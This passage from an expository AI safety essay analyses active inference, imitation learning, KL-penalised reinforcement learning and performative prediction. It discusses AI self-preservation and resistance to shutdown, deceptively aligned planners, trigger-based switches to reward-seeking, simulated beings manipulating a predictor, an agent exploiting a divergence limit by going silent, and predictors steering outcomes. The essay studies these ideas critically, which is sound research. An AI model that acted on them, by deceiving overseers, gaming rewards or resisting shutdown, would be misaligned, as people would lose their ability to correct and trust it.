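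Kuhn also describes a paraglider choosing between two climbs. The first has a 60% chance of reaching a 1 km summit, the second has a 40% chance of reaching a 1.5 km summit, and failure on either means ending up in a chasm. If preferences are proportional to exp(height), an active inference agent is indifferent, because the expected heights and the entropies are both equal. A risk-averse expected-utility agent takes the safer climb. This example seems less telling than the maze, since preferences with diminishing returns could make the active inference agent just as cautious. Kuhn then shows that an expected-utility agent with limited information processing behaves exactly like an active inference agent when it can see the state, and slightly differently when it can't.

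An agent that plans by inference assumes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions probably got it there. Unlike an agent that maximizes reward, it may favour plans that work only with luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket looks sensible if you assume that you end up rich. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) write the various planning methods as one formula with different entropy terms. One term removes the bias towards lucky plans and leaves ordinary reward maximization. Further terms turn this into active inference by making the agent value spread-out states and informative observations. In three small grid worlds, planning with all the terms worked better than planning without the first term or without the further ones.

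Supporters also value active inference for deriving perception, learning and action from one principle, with no separate bonus for curiosity. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) shows that planning can minimize the same variational free energy as perception. However, it gets this result by adding three priors to the model, chosen to reproduce the terms for risk, ambiguity and novelty, so the designer is still putting the curiosity in. It therefore seems fairest to treat active inference as reinforcement learning with a particular kind of bonus and a commitment to explicit models of the world.

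### The free energy principle

Friston's larger claim, the *free energy principle*, is that every living thing minimizes free energy. He and others have extended it to anything that persists. A fish can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so a living fish will nearly always be in water. Being on land is improbable for a fish, and in that sense surprising, so whatever keeps the fish in water also keeps its surprise low.

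In the dark-room dialogue, Thornton objects that the principle that agents minimise surprise is either false or true by definition. Someone at a football match who sees the players run around the edge of the pitch might decide that they are watching athletics, and then nothing is surprising any more. But whether their surprise has fallen depends on which interpretation we use to calculate it. If agents can have any model, the principle is true by definition, because every behaviour reduces surprise under some model. It is false if they have no model, since they should then all go to the dark room, and they don't.

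Friston accepts part of this. "The tautology here is deliberate," he says, comparing it to natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. On his account, the principle describes things that exist and is not a mechanism. Clark is more sympathetic than Thornton but thinks accidents of evolution and culture that the principle doesn't explain may have shaped much of the human mind. *The Problems with Prediction* says that applying the principle to all of life makes it easier to say where an animal's expectations come from, since evolution can supply them, but also makes the principle harder to test. A participant in the forum discussion *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* complains that the papers don't all use the same model.

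The criticism that the free energy principle is empty seems right about its widest form. In that form, the principle has the same weakness as any objective that an observer chooses after seeing what a system does. An AI system that keeps running fits the principle whether it helps people or harms them, so we can't use the principle to predict which it will do. The criticism doesn't apply to an engineered agent with a written preference distribution, because its designers have specified particular numbers, and the agent's behaviour can show that those numbers are wrong.

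### Claims of inherent safety

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) proposes building active inference agents out of language models. The agents would store their beliefs and preferences as ordinary sentences, and higher-level agents would pass preferences down to lower-level ones, with human values at the top. Wen argues that such a system would be naturally cautious, open to correction and easy to inspect. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments.

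Active inference agents avoid only what their preferences make surprising, so avoiding surprise may not make them cautious. Torresan's agents sometimes favoured a plan because they did not know where it led. People are also hard to predict, and an agent could make them more predictable by limiting what they do.

It is doubtful that active inference makes an agent open to correction. Evidence changes the agent's beliefs, but not the expectations that encode its preferences. Designers could include a preference for accepting correction, but they could also include one in a reward function.

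Readable preferences are a more substantial advantage, since a sentence is much easier to check than a billion weights. But a language model still has to interpret the sentence and act on it. Wen warns that models trained on written principles may learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little to do with their behaviour, and his own design could have the same problem.

Wen also expects the agents to develop strategies for managing resources and preserving themselves. He recommends watching for survival strategies among obsolete agents about to be phased out. As safeguards, the agents would have to state such goals in plain language, and people could audit their records. These precautions are reasonable, but a system that needs them isn't safe simply because it uses active inference.

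### Survival, information and options

Minimizing expected free energy does not always lead to instrumental convergence. Torresan's agents looked four steps ahead and preferred one tile of a grid, which gave them no reason to protect themselves. But the theory sets no limit on how far ahead an agent should look, and an agent with an open-ended future can usually do better by surviving, learning more and planning further ahead.

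*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines an agent as a system that balances curiosity with *empowerment*, a measure of how much its actions can influence what happens next. An agent's empowerment over a light is log 2, or 0.69, if the switch works and zero if it is broken. Kapelko attributes resource acquisition to empowerment and self-preservation to both drives, and finds that every standard instrumental goal fits at least one of them. He concedes that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds".

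The larger problem is that empowerment isn't part of expected free energy as defined above. The entropy term rewards an agent for ending up in varied states, whether or not it controls them. For example, a lamp that fails at random increases the entropy even if the agent has no switch for it. Kapelko also argues that training is likely to produce such agents because networks can easily approximate the function that defines them, but this doesn't show that training would favour that function.

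An active inference agent meets two premises of the risk arguments by design, because it has explicit preferences over states and plans to satisfy them. Its designers set how far ahead it plans. An agent that planned far ahead would have reason to avoid being switched off if its model included that possibility and its preferred states required it to keep running.

It is also retargetable, since changing *C* changes where it goes. Violating the independence axiom doesn't exempt it from Turner and Tadepalli's result, which doesn't require expected utility. The earlier fork has one end state on the left and three on the right. Suppose the agent's preferences are 0.4 for the left state and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, and only the final state counts. A reward maximizer goes left. An agent that minimizes risk and can randomize matches its preferences exactly, so it goes right 60% of the time.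 However we rearrange these four numbers, this agent is more likely to go right than left, while the reward maximizer goes right in 18 of the 24 arrangements. With sharper preferences of 0.7, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, the two agents favor the same side in each arrangement. The risk minimizer's extra tendency to go right comes from spreading its choices over more outcomes, which is closer to choosing at random than to seeking power.

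The novelty term creates a different risk. An agent that doesn't know what happens when someone sets off a fire alarm has some reason to set one off, whatever its preferences are. This motive fades as the agent learns, but a single experiment could do harm.

Such an agent may accept a surprisingly high chance of catastrophe if its preferences are soft. Suppose the lamp example also includes a catastrophe, with a preference of one in a billion. A plan with a 1% chance of catastrophe and, otherwise, the lamp that works 80% of the time has a risk of about 0.15. The perfect lamp with no chance of catastrophe has a risk of 0.22, so the agent accepts the 1% chance. Doubling *β* reverses this choice. Setting the preference for catastrophe to exactly zero would make the risk infinite for any plan that might cause one. But a realistic model gives almost every plan some tiny chance of catastrophe,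 and an agent can't choose between plans that all have infinite risk.

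## Imitation learning

In imitation learning, a system learns to copy a *demonstrator*, usually a person. Its designers don't have to write down what it should prefer, as they must before an active inference agent can act. Hardly anyone wants to wipe out humanity, so an accurate copy of a person presumably wouldn't want to either. Whether this justifies confidence depends on how accurate the copy is and what developers do to it afterwards.

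### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, starts from recordings of situations *s* and the actions *a* that the demonstrator took in them. The policy *π* gives each possible action a probability, and the loss for each recorded pair is the *cross-entropy*,

−log *π*(*a* | *s*).

The loss is close to zero if the policy gave the recorded action a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The first stage of training a language model works the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next word or piece of a word as the action.

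Suppose a driver turns left at a certain junction on 70% of days and right on the others. If the policy gives left a probability of *q*, the average loss is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A policy that turned left 99% of the time would have a loss of 1.39. Even if the right turn always leads into a traffic jam, the best imitator keeps turning right on 30% of days, because the loss doesn't depend on what happens after the turn. Behaviour cloning is therefore training-level optimization, but it optimizes how closely the policy matches the demonstrator rather than the results of its actions.

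### Compounding errors

A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If a model trained to imitate these recordings drifts a little, it reaches situations its training hardly covered, makes worse mistakes there, and drifts further.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a policy's mistakes can add to its total penalty, where each step's penalty is between 0 and 1. If the policy errs in a fraction *ε* of the situations the demonstrator meets, its total penalty over *T* steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most *T*²*ε*. One factor of *T* appears because a mistake can happen at any step, and the other because it can spoil all the steps that follow. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 100,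 the highest total possible, so it guarantees nothing. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 1.

Real cases can come fairly close to this. Suppose a learner predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, using the previous digit to predict each one, and makes a mistake 1% of the time. In training it is given the correct previous digit, but in use it has only its own previous prediction. One mistake then makes every later digit wrong until another mistake cancels it. The learner gets about 0.5 digits wrong in a sequence of 10 and about 29 in a sequence of 100, according to a formula that Ross and colleagues cite.

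Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples where the learner needs them:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and have the expert label every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. Add these examples to the data, train again and repeat.

The extra cost is now roughly *uTε*, where *ε* is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and *u* is the most extra cost a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 2, the bound for 100 steps falls from 100 to about 2. But if one wrong action can send the car off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic in *T* again.

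*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used DAgger to train small language models to repair software. A larger model took some of the turns, fewer as training went on, and labelled every turn with the action it would have taken. The small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solved 27.3% and 29.8% of a standard set of problems, beating the best alternative method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. That alternative also trained each small model on its own attempts, so training on the situations its mistakes lead to can't explain the whole gain. The larger model's turns probably helped too, by keeping early attempts from failing before they reached anything useful.

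The quadratic bound is also not fully general. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that when the learner is trained with a cross-entropy loss, the gap between its performance and the demonstrator's can grow only linearly with *T*, even without DAgger. The result assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong dependence on the horizon in its experiments, and suggested that the main cause may be that the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy, rather than that it has too few demonstrations.

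A machine that imitates people rarely sees everything they see. Suppose the people in the recordings know which of two doors hides a prize and always open that one. An imitator that doesn't know picks the left door at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it does theirs, it will conclude that the prize is on the left. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) prevents this by having the agent update its beliefs only on how the world responds, not on its own actions. The imitator then still gives the left door a 50% chance of hiding the prize until the door opens.

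### Takeover as a bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider a much more advanced imitator that copies people very well. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation. Since training pushes the imitator to be indistinguishable from people, anyone who predicts this outcome needs a careful argument. Cohen and Hutter examine six such arguments and reject them all.

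#### The attention director

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay that to predict a person well, a network may need a component that decides what to think about next, with the goal of predicting accurately. By instrumental convergence, he argued, this component would then try to take control of humanity and devote all available resources to the prediction.

Cohen and Hutter point out that finishing one prediction is a very short-term goal, which gives the component less reason to gather resources. Their main reply is that if the component models its own actions, Occam's razor favours a simple model in which it has no power over the outside world. In that model, a choice about attention changes the rest of the computation, and nothing matters after the prediction comes out. In a more complicated model, the same choice also changes a physical computer on Earth, and its effects might leak out through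 a hardware fault. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a computation affects nothing outside until it produces its output.

The complicated model requires something extra even if the predictor already needs a detailed model of Earth that includes this computer. A model of Earth covers only what the component actually does, but to choose, the component has to work out what would follow from actions it doesn't take. That requires an additional rule connecting each possible choice to the memory of one particular machine, and the component has no evidence for such a rule.

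This reply seems strong for a component whose work ends with each prediction. It is weaker if people act on the system's outputs and the results enter later training data, because the outputs then visibly affect what the system has to predict.

#### The Cartesian demon

In 2016, Paul Christiano suggested that simulated beings could manipulate an ideal predictor of human behaviour, though he considers this only possibly correct. Such a predictor bases its predictions on every program that could have produced its data, with more weight on shorter programs. One such program simulates a universe where intelligent beings evolve. These beings suspect that a predictor somewhere is running programs like theirs, so they broadcast sequences that might match its data. If a broadcast matches human behaviour so far, the predictor gives the program substantial weight. The beings can then insert a well-timed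 "mistake", such as an output that leads people to build an AI that serves the beings.

The beings don't know what data the predictor has, so they have to guess. In Christiano's version, they pick at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. Cohen and Hutter reply that a program could pick from those worlds directly and leave the beings out. Suppose it takes 100 bits to define such worlds, 1,000 to single out ours and 200 to specify where in it the data come from. The direct program then needs 1,300 bits, and the program with the beings needs perhaps 50 more to describe them and their decision to broadcast. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the direct program has about 10¹⁵ times the weight of the other. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, we should also believe that a demon is producing everything we see.

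The step about program length is disputable. A few physical laws that eventually produce such beings might be shorter to write down than any direct definition of "important and easy to exploit". But the argument also assumes an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, and a real network has too little to simulate a universe when it predicts a word.

#### Deceptive alignment in an imitator

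Applying Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment to imitation learning means supposing that the imitator contains a deceptively aligned planner. This planner believes that training will change its parameters if the imitator imitates badly, and that it can pursue its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that *Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrated this idea only with reinforcement learning, and they doubt that it applies to imitation learning.

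They argue that imitation training does not select for these beliefs in the planner. A component survives training by helping the network predict accurately, and each prediction ends before the next parameter update. The planner could help with prediction just as well if it treated the world as ending with the current computation. It also wouldn't need a belief about which future network counts as "itself", since existing planning programs work without one.

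The planner would also have trouble protecting itself from being trained away. Some part of the network must work out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful function is to approve that answer every time, which a constant "yes" would do equally well. Updates that improve the imitation would tend to put the planner's parameters to better use, and the planner couldn't steer those updates because it has only one acceptable choice. Sharing parameters with the imitating part wouldn't prevent this. Cohen and Hutter compare the situation to a network that has learned to name the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs. If training continues with pictures alone, the ability to recognize artists fades.

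They concede that the argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's design. It gives good reason to think that imitation training wouldn't favour such a planner, but weaker reason to think that training would soon remove one, because gradient descent hardly changes parameters that hardly affect the loss.

#### Optimality, stories and subroutines

The other three arguments fail more quickly:

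- **Simplicity of optimality.** David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) is the source of the worry that "achieve X" may be simpler to learn than "achieve X as a person would". An imitator might then pursue X in the most effective way, by taking over. Cohen and Hutter answer that nobody in the data ever pursued anything that way, so the two are easy to tell apart. A model that behaved like a person in most contexts and like a perfect optimizer in a few would also be more complicated.
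- **Character destiny.** In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to believe that it is the superintelligence in a tale about a takeover, and continues the tale. But human authors can describe the conquest of a fictional world without knowing how to conquer the real one, so an imitation of their writing wouldn't contain a working plan. (An imitator with access to email and a bank account could still commit the lesser crimes that authors do know how to describe.)
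- **The rational subroutine.** Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate people choosing means to ends must contain that ability, which could then turn to taking over. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan in a fairly lazy way, and that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. A subroutine that composes an email as part of a prediction hasn't sent it.

### Power, goals and long-term learning

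The simple argument also has a gap. No one has ever controlled all of humanity, but mainly because no one has been able to. Plenty of people have seized as much power as they could. The data don't show what a person would do with the means to take everything, so an imitator could match the data perfectly and still behave in any number of ways once it had those means. The argument holds up better against extinction than against tyranny, since very few people would want their own families and friends dead.

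Part of the reassurance therefore comes from the imitator being no more powerful than a person, which may not last. Thousands of fast copies working together would be more powerful than the person they imitate. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are predictors, not imitators* adds that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. Superhuman prediction means we can't rely on the system being weak, though it doesn't by itself give the system inhuman aims, because its outputs still resemble what people write.

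An imitator may also learn to pursue goals. People plan, so a system that models their decisions well should learn something like their planning, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* makes this its main argument, and it is harder to dismiss than the argument about simplicity, because the data would be strong evidence that the demonstrators are not "a perfect planner bent on world conquest" but much weaker evidence against "a human-like planner whose goals differ slightly from theirs". Ortega treats imitation as an alternative foundation for agency that has no built-in reward, yet shows that his ideal imitator can learn any computable pattern of behaviour, including reward maximization.

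An accurate copy of an ambitious person would have preferences over outcomes, a long horizon and plans, even though none of these appear in the training loss. It could also be retargeted, since a user can ask a language model to continue a text by a saint or a swindler. Imitation helps mainly with the last premise of the risk arguments, because most people would not accept humanity being permanently disempowered to get what they want, and a good copy of them wouldn't either.

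The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that pure imitation can produce a very capable system. People can enter an unfamiliar field and understand it after months or years, but he thinks a network with fixed weights can copy only the learning they do within seconds. He imagines training a network on snapshots of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself, as it improves from beginner to a chess rating of 2500. He is confident that the network wouldn't continue the improvement to 3500 without further training. Others reply that a language model could carry out the search in its own text by writing out positions and evaluations.

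If Byrnes is right, developers will add some other way of learning, and the argument from imitation will no longer apply to the resulting system. For example, a Pac-Man program that copies players who are always kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it then learns from the score.

### An imitator that asks for help

An ordinary imitator always acts, even in a situation unlike any it has seen. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that hands the decision back to the demonstrator when it is unsure. At each step, it does the following:

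1. It weights a list of possible models of the demonstrator by how well each has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far.
2. Starting from the heaviest, it keeps a model if the model's weight is at least *α* times the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it kept gives that action.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

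Suppose the imitator keeps two models of a driver, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heavier model gives braking a probability of 80% and swerving 20%. The other gives braking 50%, swerving 40% and accelerating 10%. The imitator brakes 50% of the time, swerves 20% and asks 30%. It never accelerates on its own, whereas an imitator that averaged the two models would accelerate 3% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues tried this in a small simulation of a travel agent recommending restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations no longer seemed to match their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps it requested help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

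The guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list. If that policy starts with weight *w*, it stays among the models the imitator keeps, at every step, with probability at least 1 − *α*/*w*. While it is there, the imitator can't give any action more probability than the demonstrator would. The expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite, so the imitator must ask less and less often. If it went on asking at least 10% of the time, every step would add at least 0.001 and the sum would grow without limit. The probability of any bad event also has an upper bound, which falls toward zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. The guarantees don't require an environment that restarts after a failure, so they would apply to tasks like driving, where a crash can't be undone.

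However, these guarantees are very loose. If *w* is one in a thousand, *α* is a hundredth of that and there are two possible actions, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10¹⁹. An imitator could ask for help every second for longer than the age of the universe without exceeding it. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption about the list is also unrealistic for a human demonstrator, because no computer model will match a person exactly.

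### Adding reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning. To keep it from changing too much, they often penalize it for straying from the *base policy*, which is the model that imitation produced. The training then maximizes

average reward − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

where *π*₀ is the base policy, *β* sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the same divergence that measures risk in active inference. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this amounts to updating a prior, the base policy, on evidence that the reward supplies. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to *π*₀ exp(*R*/*β*), where *R* is the answer's reward.

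Suppose the base policy gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the first answer has reward 0 and the second has reward 1, and *β* is 0.5. The best policy gives them about 55% and 45% of the time, for a score of 0.25. Always giving the first answer scores −0.05, and always giving the second scores −0.15. The mixture scores higher than either answer alone, as in the unreliable lamp example, so this objective violates the independence axiom. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the second answer.

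Violating the axiom doesn't make the result safe. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail when the base policy only predicts what a trusted person would do. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the base policy is unsure and gives it a 1% probability. A new policy that also gives it 1% has zero divergence from the base policy for that action, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

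Their main theorem shows how an agent can exploit this uncertainty. The base policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives shorter programs more weight. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that models the trusted person. Modify it to behave identically until some event *E* happens, and from then on to pursue the agent's reward almost perfectly.
2. If *E* has never happened, the modified program fits all the data as well as the original.
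3. The modification adds only the length needed to describe *E*, the reward function and a target score, plus a small constant. If that comes to 20 bits, the modified program has at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.
4. When *E* happens, the agent can therefore switch to near-perfect reward-seeking for a total penalty of about 20 bits, however long it goes on afterwards.

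The event could be as simple as the date first reading 1 January 2030. More training data helps very little. With more data, some simple events will already have happened, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The theorem matters most if near-maximal reward requires something terrible, such as seizing control of the reward signal.

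Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild version of the effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral generated the student's replies, and the agent received more reward the more positive those replies sounded. A limit on the total divergence over the conversation kept the agent near Mixtral's own behaviour. The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and after a few silences Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. In one version the limit was 10 nats (units of divergence based on the natural logarithm), which roughly allows behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Probably fewer than one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5 compared these transcripts with ones from the unmodified model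 and rated the unmodified model's better 85% of the time.

Longer conversations with the same total limit didn't weaken the effect, and with a limit of 20 nats they made silence more common. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per word. They also say that the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem, because the agent was far too weak to plan a takeover. The experiment does show reinforcement learning pulling an imitator toward simple behaviour that is unlike a person's but incurs a low penalty.

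As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the conservative imitator as the base policy. It never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would, as long as the person's true policy is among the models it keeps. Any policy that stays close to the imitator must then stay at least as close to the person, and an action the person would never take carries an infinite penalty. But nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator in a large network. Ensembles of models might be a start, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on them where a mistake could be catastrophic. The remedy would also rule out good methods that no person would think of, which are often why developers use reinforcement learning.

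*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the idea of asking for help but drops the imitation. Its agent maximizes expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a large negative reward, say −100. Suppose it is used to rewards of about 0.9 and thinks a new plan has a 99% chance of yielding 1 and a 1% chance of yielding −100. The plan's expected reward is −0.01, so the agent doesn't try it. If the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and that it never causes an event of any simply described kind before a mentor has caused one of that kind. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and its safety depends on the mentors behaving well. The agent fits the expected-utility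 picture better than any imitator does, yet it avoids drastic plans because it believes they could bring a large loss.

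## Predictors whose outputs change what they predict

Imitation training gives a network little reason to gather power, partly because each prediction is finished before it can affect anything outside. But people then read the predictions and act on them, which can change the outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions forecasts of inflation, which change what consumers buy and therefore inflation itself, and forecasts of crime, which change where police patrol. Does this give a system trained only to predict a reason to make the world more predictable?

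### One loss, two predictions

Suppose a website announces a probability *p* that a struggling bank will fail this year. Some depositors withdraw their money when they read a high number, so the chance of failure becomes

*q* = 0.2 + 0.4*p*.

The loss is the squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the bank fails and *p*² if it survives. On average this is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

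The first term on the right measures how far the announcement is from the true chance. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when *q* is 1/2.

Ordinary retraining treats past outcomes as given. The developers collect the results of many such cases, fit the predictor to them, announce the new number and repeat. If they start by announcing 0.8, 52% of the banks fail, so they next announce 0.52. The announcements then fall to 0.408, 0.363 and 0.345, and eventually settle at 1/3, where the true chance of failure is also 1/3. The predictor is then *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a probability of 1/3 happen a third of the time. Its expected loss is 0.222.

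Now suppose that training tries different announcements and keeps whichever has the lowest average loss. Substituting the formula for *q* gives an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.2*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0. This announcement is wrong, because the bank still has a 20% chance of failing, but its expected loss is only 0.200. The error adds 0.040 to the loss, but the event has become more predictable, which reduces the loss by 0.062.

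The two processes differ in how much of the loss's slope they follow. With *q* held fixed, the slope is 2(*p* − *q*), and the effect of *p* on *q* adds 0.4(1 − 2*p*). Retraining follows only the first term, while trial and error follows both, as does reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward. A company that releases two versions and keeps the one with the lower error after release also follows both. It would discard the calibrated version, even though neither version plans anything or models its own influence.

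### Stable and optimal points

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this subject *performative prediction*. Let *L*(*p*, *r*) be the expected loss of predicting *p* when the announced prediction is *r*. A prediction *p*\* is *performatively stable* if *L*(*p*, *p*\*) is lowest at *p* = *p*\*, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if *L*(*p*, *p*) is lowest at *p* = *p*\*. In the bank example, 1/3 is stable and 0 is optimal. Retraining converges here because the chance of failure changes by less than the announcement does.

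A stable prediction can still do harm. Suppose that 5% of banks fail if the announced failure rate is below 50%, and 95% fail otherwise. Announcing 5% and announcing 95% are then both calibrated, and both have an expected squared error of 0.0475. Retraining can reach either one, depending on where it starts. Because the losses are equal, even a training process that rewards a predictor for reducing its loss by influencing outcomes would not favor the announcement that leaves most banks standing.

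Abram Demski discussed these questions in two essays from 2019. *Partial Agency* is about systems that optimize through some of their effects and not through others. An ideal predictor, for instance, adjusts its beliefs to match the world without changing the world to match them. Retraining in the first bank example is partial in the same way because it ignores the second term of the slope. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about a prediction machine whose makers disagree over whether it will drift toward self-fulfilling prophecies.

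John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine's model of the world might include a Predict-O-Matic that the machine doesn't recognize as itself. This could prevent deliberate manipulation, in which the machine works out what its own announcement will do. It wouldn't help when the company keeps whichever version has the lower error, because the company does the selecting.

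### Scoring rules

Using a *strictly proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, as the loss doesn't remove the incentive. Under such a rule, a predictor gets its best expected score only by reporting its true beliefs, as long as the prediction can't affect the outcome. But every rule of this kind gives better expected scores when the event is closer to certain, so a predictor with influence can gain by making the event more certain.

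Some rules make the incentive small. One strictly proper rule gives the predictor a score of *e*^(*kp*)(1 + *k*(1 − *p*)) if the bank fails and *e*^(*kp*)(1 − *kp*) if it survives, where *k* is a positive number. In the first bank example, a predictor with full credit for its influence does best by announcing 1/3 + 2/(3*k*), which is 0.4 when *k* is 10 and 0.34 when *k* is 100. But the scores become extreme. When *k* is 100, raising the announcement by 0.1 multiplies the factor *e*^(*kp*) by about 22,000. No rule can make the incentive small in general for events with three or more possible outcomes.

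*Joint Scoring Rules* uses competition instead. A decision-maker asks what would follow from each of several actions. A single predictor scored on accuracy gains by steering the decision-maker toward the action with the most predictable result. This advantage disappears if two predictors compete and each can gain only what the other loses.

The idea also works for the bank. Suppose two predictors announce *p*₁ and *p*₂, depositors respond to the average, and each predictor earns the other's squared error minus its own. The unpredictability of the event adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels, and the first predictor earns

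(*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)².

Its best announcement is 1/3, whatever the other predictor announces. This seems a better remedy than an extreme scoring rule, because it removes the reward for predictability instead of outweighing it.

### Conditioning a predictive model

A predictor with no incentive to influence anything can still be dangerous because of what it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and detailed account of this. It treats a language model as a model of the world that predicts what a set of "cameras" will record. The cameras are the process that collects the model's training text. The model takes a prompt as text that has appeared and predicts what would appear next.

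They assume the predictor is *myopic*, meaning it makes each prediction as good as possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its accuracy. But if it were predicting an agent that would, it might output that agent's plans.

A prompt can specify only what someone would observe, not what is true. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title of a paper announcing a full solution to aligning AI with human intentions. The model wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also described the paper as a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote an introduction claiming that the report contained the full solution. Better prompts can therefore produce more confident text without making it more likely to be correct.

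Asking for very impressive text carries a further risk. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that people will publish a convincing solution this year, and a three-in-a-million chance that a hidden, malicious AI will publish something that looks like one. Given only that such a text exists, a model should assign a 75% probability to the AI having written it. The more accurate the model, the better it will imitate that AI, including any trap in the text. Asking for text from the distant future has the same problem, since powerful AIs may write much of it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking for the work of people in situations without advanced AI, and they warn that asking a model to play an AI assistant means asking it to predict an AI.

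Later evidence supports the concern about predicting AIs. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites Anthropic's finding that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes AI systems more likely to behave that way. Published warnings about AI could then be partly self-fulfilling, because they become training data. There is less support for the assumption that a language model is purely a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether it applied to models trained further with reinforcement learning, which now include nearly all widely used ones.

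### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a powerful predictor that has no goals for what happens in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it the *Scientist AI*. One part generates theories of cause and effect and gives more weight to those that are short and explain the data well. The other part estimates the probability of an answer to a question by averaging over the theories. Bengio and his colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the ways of affecting the world, and tries to leave out the goals.

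They give several reasons to expect the network to have no goals. Training compares the network with a fixed set of data, so the network can lower the loss only by changing its own parameters. The network keeps no memory between questions in which a plan could persist. A theory that includes a hidden agenda also needs a longer description, so it gets less weight. Each consistent question has one correct probability, so the network has no freedom to pick an answer for its effects.

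That last reason fails for self-fulfilling predictions. In the second bank example, 5% and 95% are both correct if announced. Bengio and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest asking the system what would happen if someone deleted its answer before anyone read it. This removes the answer's influence, but the system is then no longer predicting what will happen if people do read it. If the first bank has a 25% chance of failing when nobody announces anything, the system answers 25%, and publishing that answer raises the chance to 30%.

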